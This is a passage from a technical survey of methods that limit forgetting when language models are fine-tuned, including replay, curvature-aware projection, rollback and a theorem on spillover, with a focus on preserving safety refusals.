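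Two other methods are less drastic than returning to an old model. *Replay on Demand* (2026) decides when to replay by measuring how far the loss on each replay example has risen above its value in the original model. It can react only to forgetting that raises the loss on the available examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs a model after fine-tuning. It raises the model's loss on harmful content, using curvature to choose changes that preserve performance on the new task, and reports fewer harmful answers with similar or better usefulness.

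### Less room for the new task

Protecting even a few hundred directions in a model with billions of parameters can hinder learning of a new task, because new-task gradients tend to concentrate where the old task is sensitive. If they pointed in random directions, the protection would have almost no effect on new learning. In *PACE* (2026), a study of audio classifiers, gradient projection cut forgetting on a set of singing recordings from 57.9 to 23.7 points, while the average of the best accuracies reached on each task fell from 92.1% to 88.2%.

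The CrispEdit experiments show how the trade-off changes with the strength of the protection. For ZsRE and CounterFact, the table gives the percentage of edited facts answered correctly, followed by the GSM8K score.

| Share of curvature removed | ZsRE edits | GSM8K after ZsRE | CounterFact edits | GSM8K after CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| 70% | 80.5% | 76.0% | 75.7% | 72.5% |
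| 90% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| 99% | 37.8% | 73.0% | 51.6% | 76.5% |

Removing 99% of the estimated curvature blocked many of the edits and preserved mathematical ability no better than removing 90%. Too little protection also hurt the edits on CounterFact, probably because a damaged model is worse at answering any question. The best setting differed between the two datasets, so a developer would have to search for it.

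Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere if the two sets of inputs depend on the same directions. They consider the span of the output gradients on the fine-tuning examples. Let γ² be the smallest mean squared change in outputs on other inputs, to first order, that a step of length 1 within this span can cause. Then

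mean squared change elsewhere ≥ c γ²‖r‖²/σ²

where r lists the changes that the new examples require, σ is the most that a step of length 1 can change those outputs, and c is a constant. The argument is that fitting the new examples requires moving at least about ‖r‖/σ, that gradient descent stays almost entirely within the span, and that every direction in the span affects the other inputs.

The theorem assumes a squared loss, plain gradient descent, and the lazy regime, in which the output gradients hardly change during fine-tuning. The bound gets weaker as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because γ depends on the least harmful direction in a larger span. The bound may describe a short run fairly well, but it is of little use for a long one that moves the model far enough for its gradients to change direction.

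It also doesn't cover projected training, which can leave the span. Take a linear model with two weights whose output on the new input (1, 1) has to rise by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights by (0.5, 0.5), which also raises the output on an old input (1, 0) by 0.5. Projecting against (1, 0) gives the change (0, 1), which fits the new example and leaves the old output unchanged.

The more similar the two inputs are, the farther the model has to move. If the old input is (1, 0.9), the only change that works is (−9, 10), which is about 19 times as long as the unprotected one. In a nonlinear model with the same curvature in both directions, the extra length would multiply the second-order term by about 360. Projection then removes the linear damage but causes much more drift from curvature. If the old input is also (1, 1), no change can raise one output and preserve the other, so the developer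 has to give up part of one task.

Limiting how far the weights move doesn't avoid this conflict. Awasthi and colleagues trained a small attention model with a penalty on movement away from its original weights. This greatly reduced the movement, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large. A strict enough limit would cap the spillover, but in the theorem's setting it would do so by keeping the model from fully fitting the new examples.

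### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra computation | Stored data | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | About 11% more training examples in the 10% setting | Old examples, or text from the original model | A step lowers the protected loss if the old pull outweighs the conflict and the step is short enough |
| Curvature-aware projection | One curvature estimate, then very little per step | Two matrices for each protected layer | A small second-order rise near the start, if the estimate is accurate and the actual steps stay in the allowed directions |
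| Sharpness-aware pre-training | Double the cost of the phase that uses it | None | Nothing for a particular behavior |
| Distance limit | Almost none | The original parameters | A rise of at most ½βR² from a minimum, if the curvature is at most β |
| Rollback | Regular testing | Saved models and a held-out test | The retained model passed the test |

For preserving refusals, replay and rollback seem like the best remedies to try first, because a developer can easily write or generate the examples and neither remedy needs a curvature estimate. Replay and rollback should use different requests, though, because a model can improve on the requests it replays while getting worse on others. Curvature-aware projection is more attractive when the protected behavior is too broad to cover with replayed examples, as with general knowledge.
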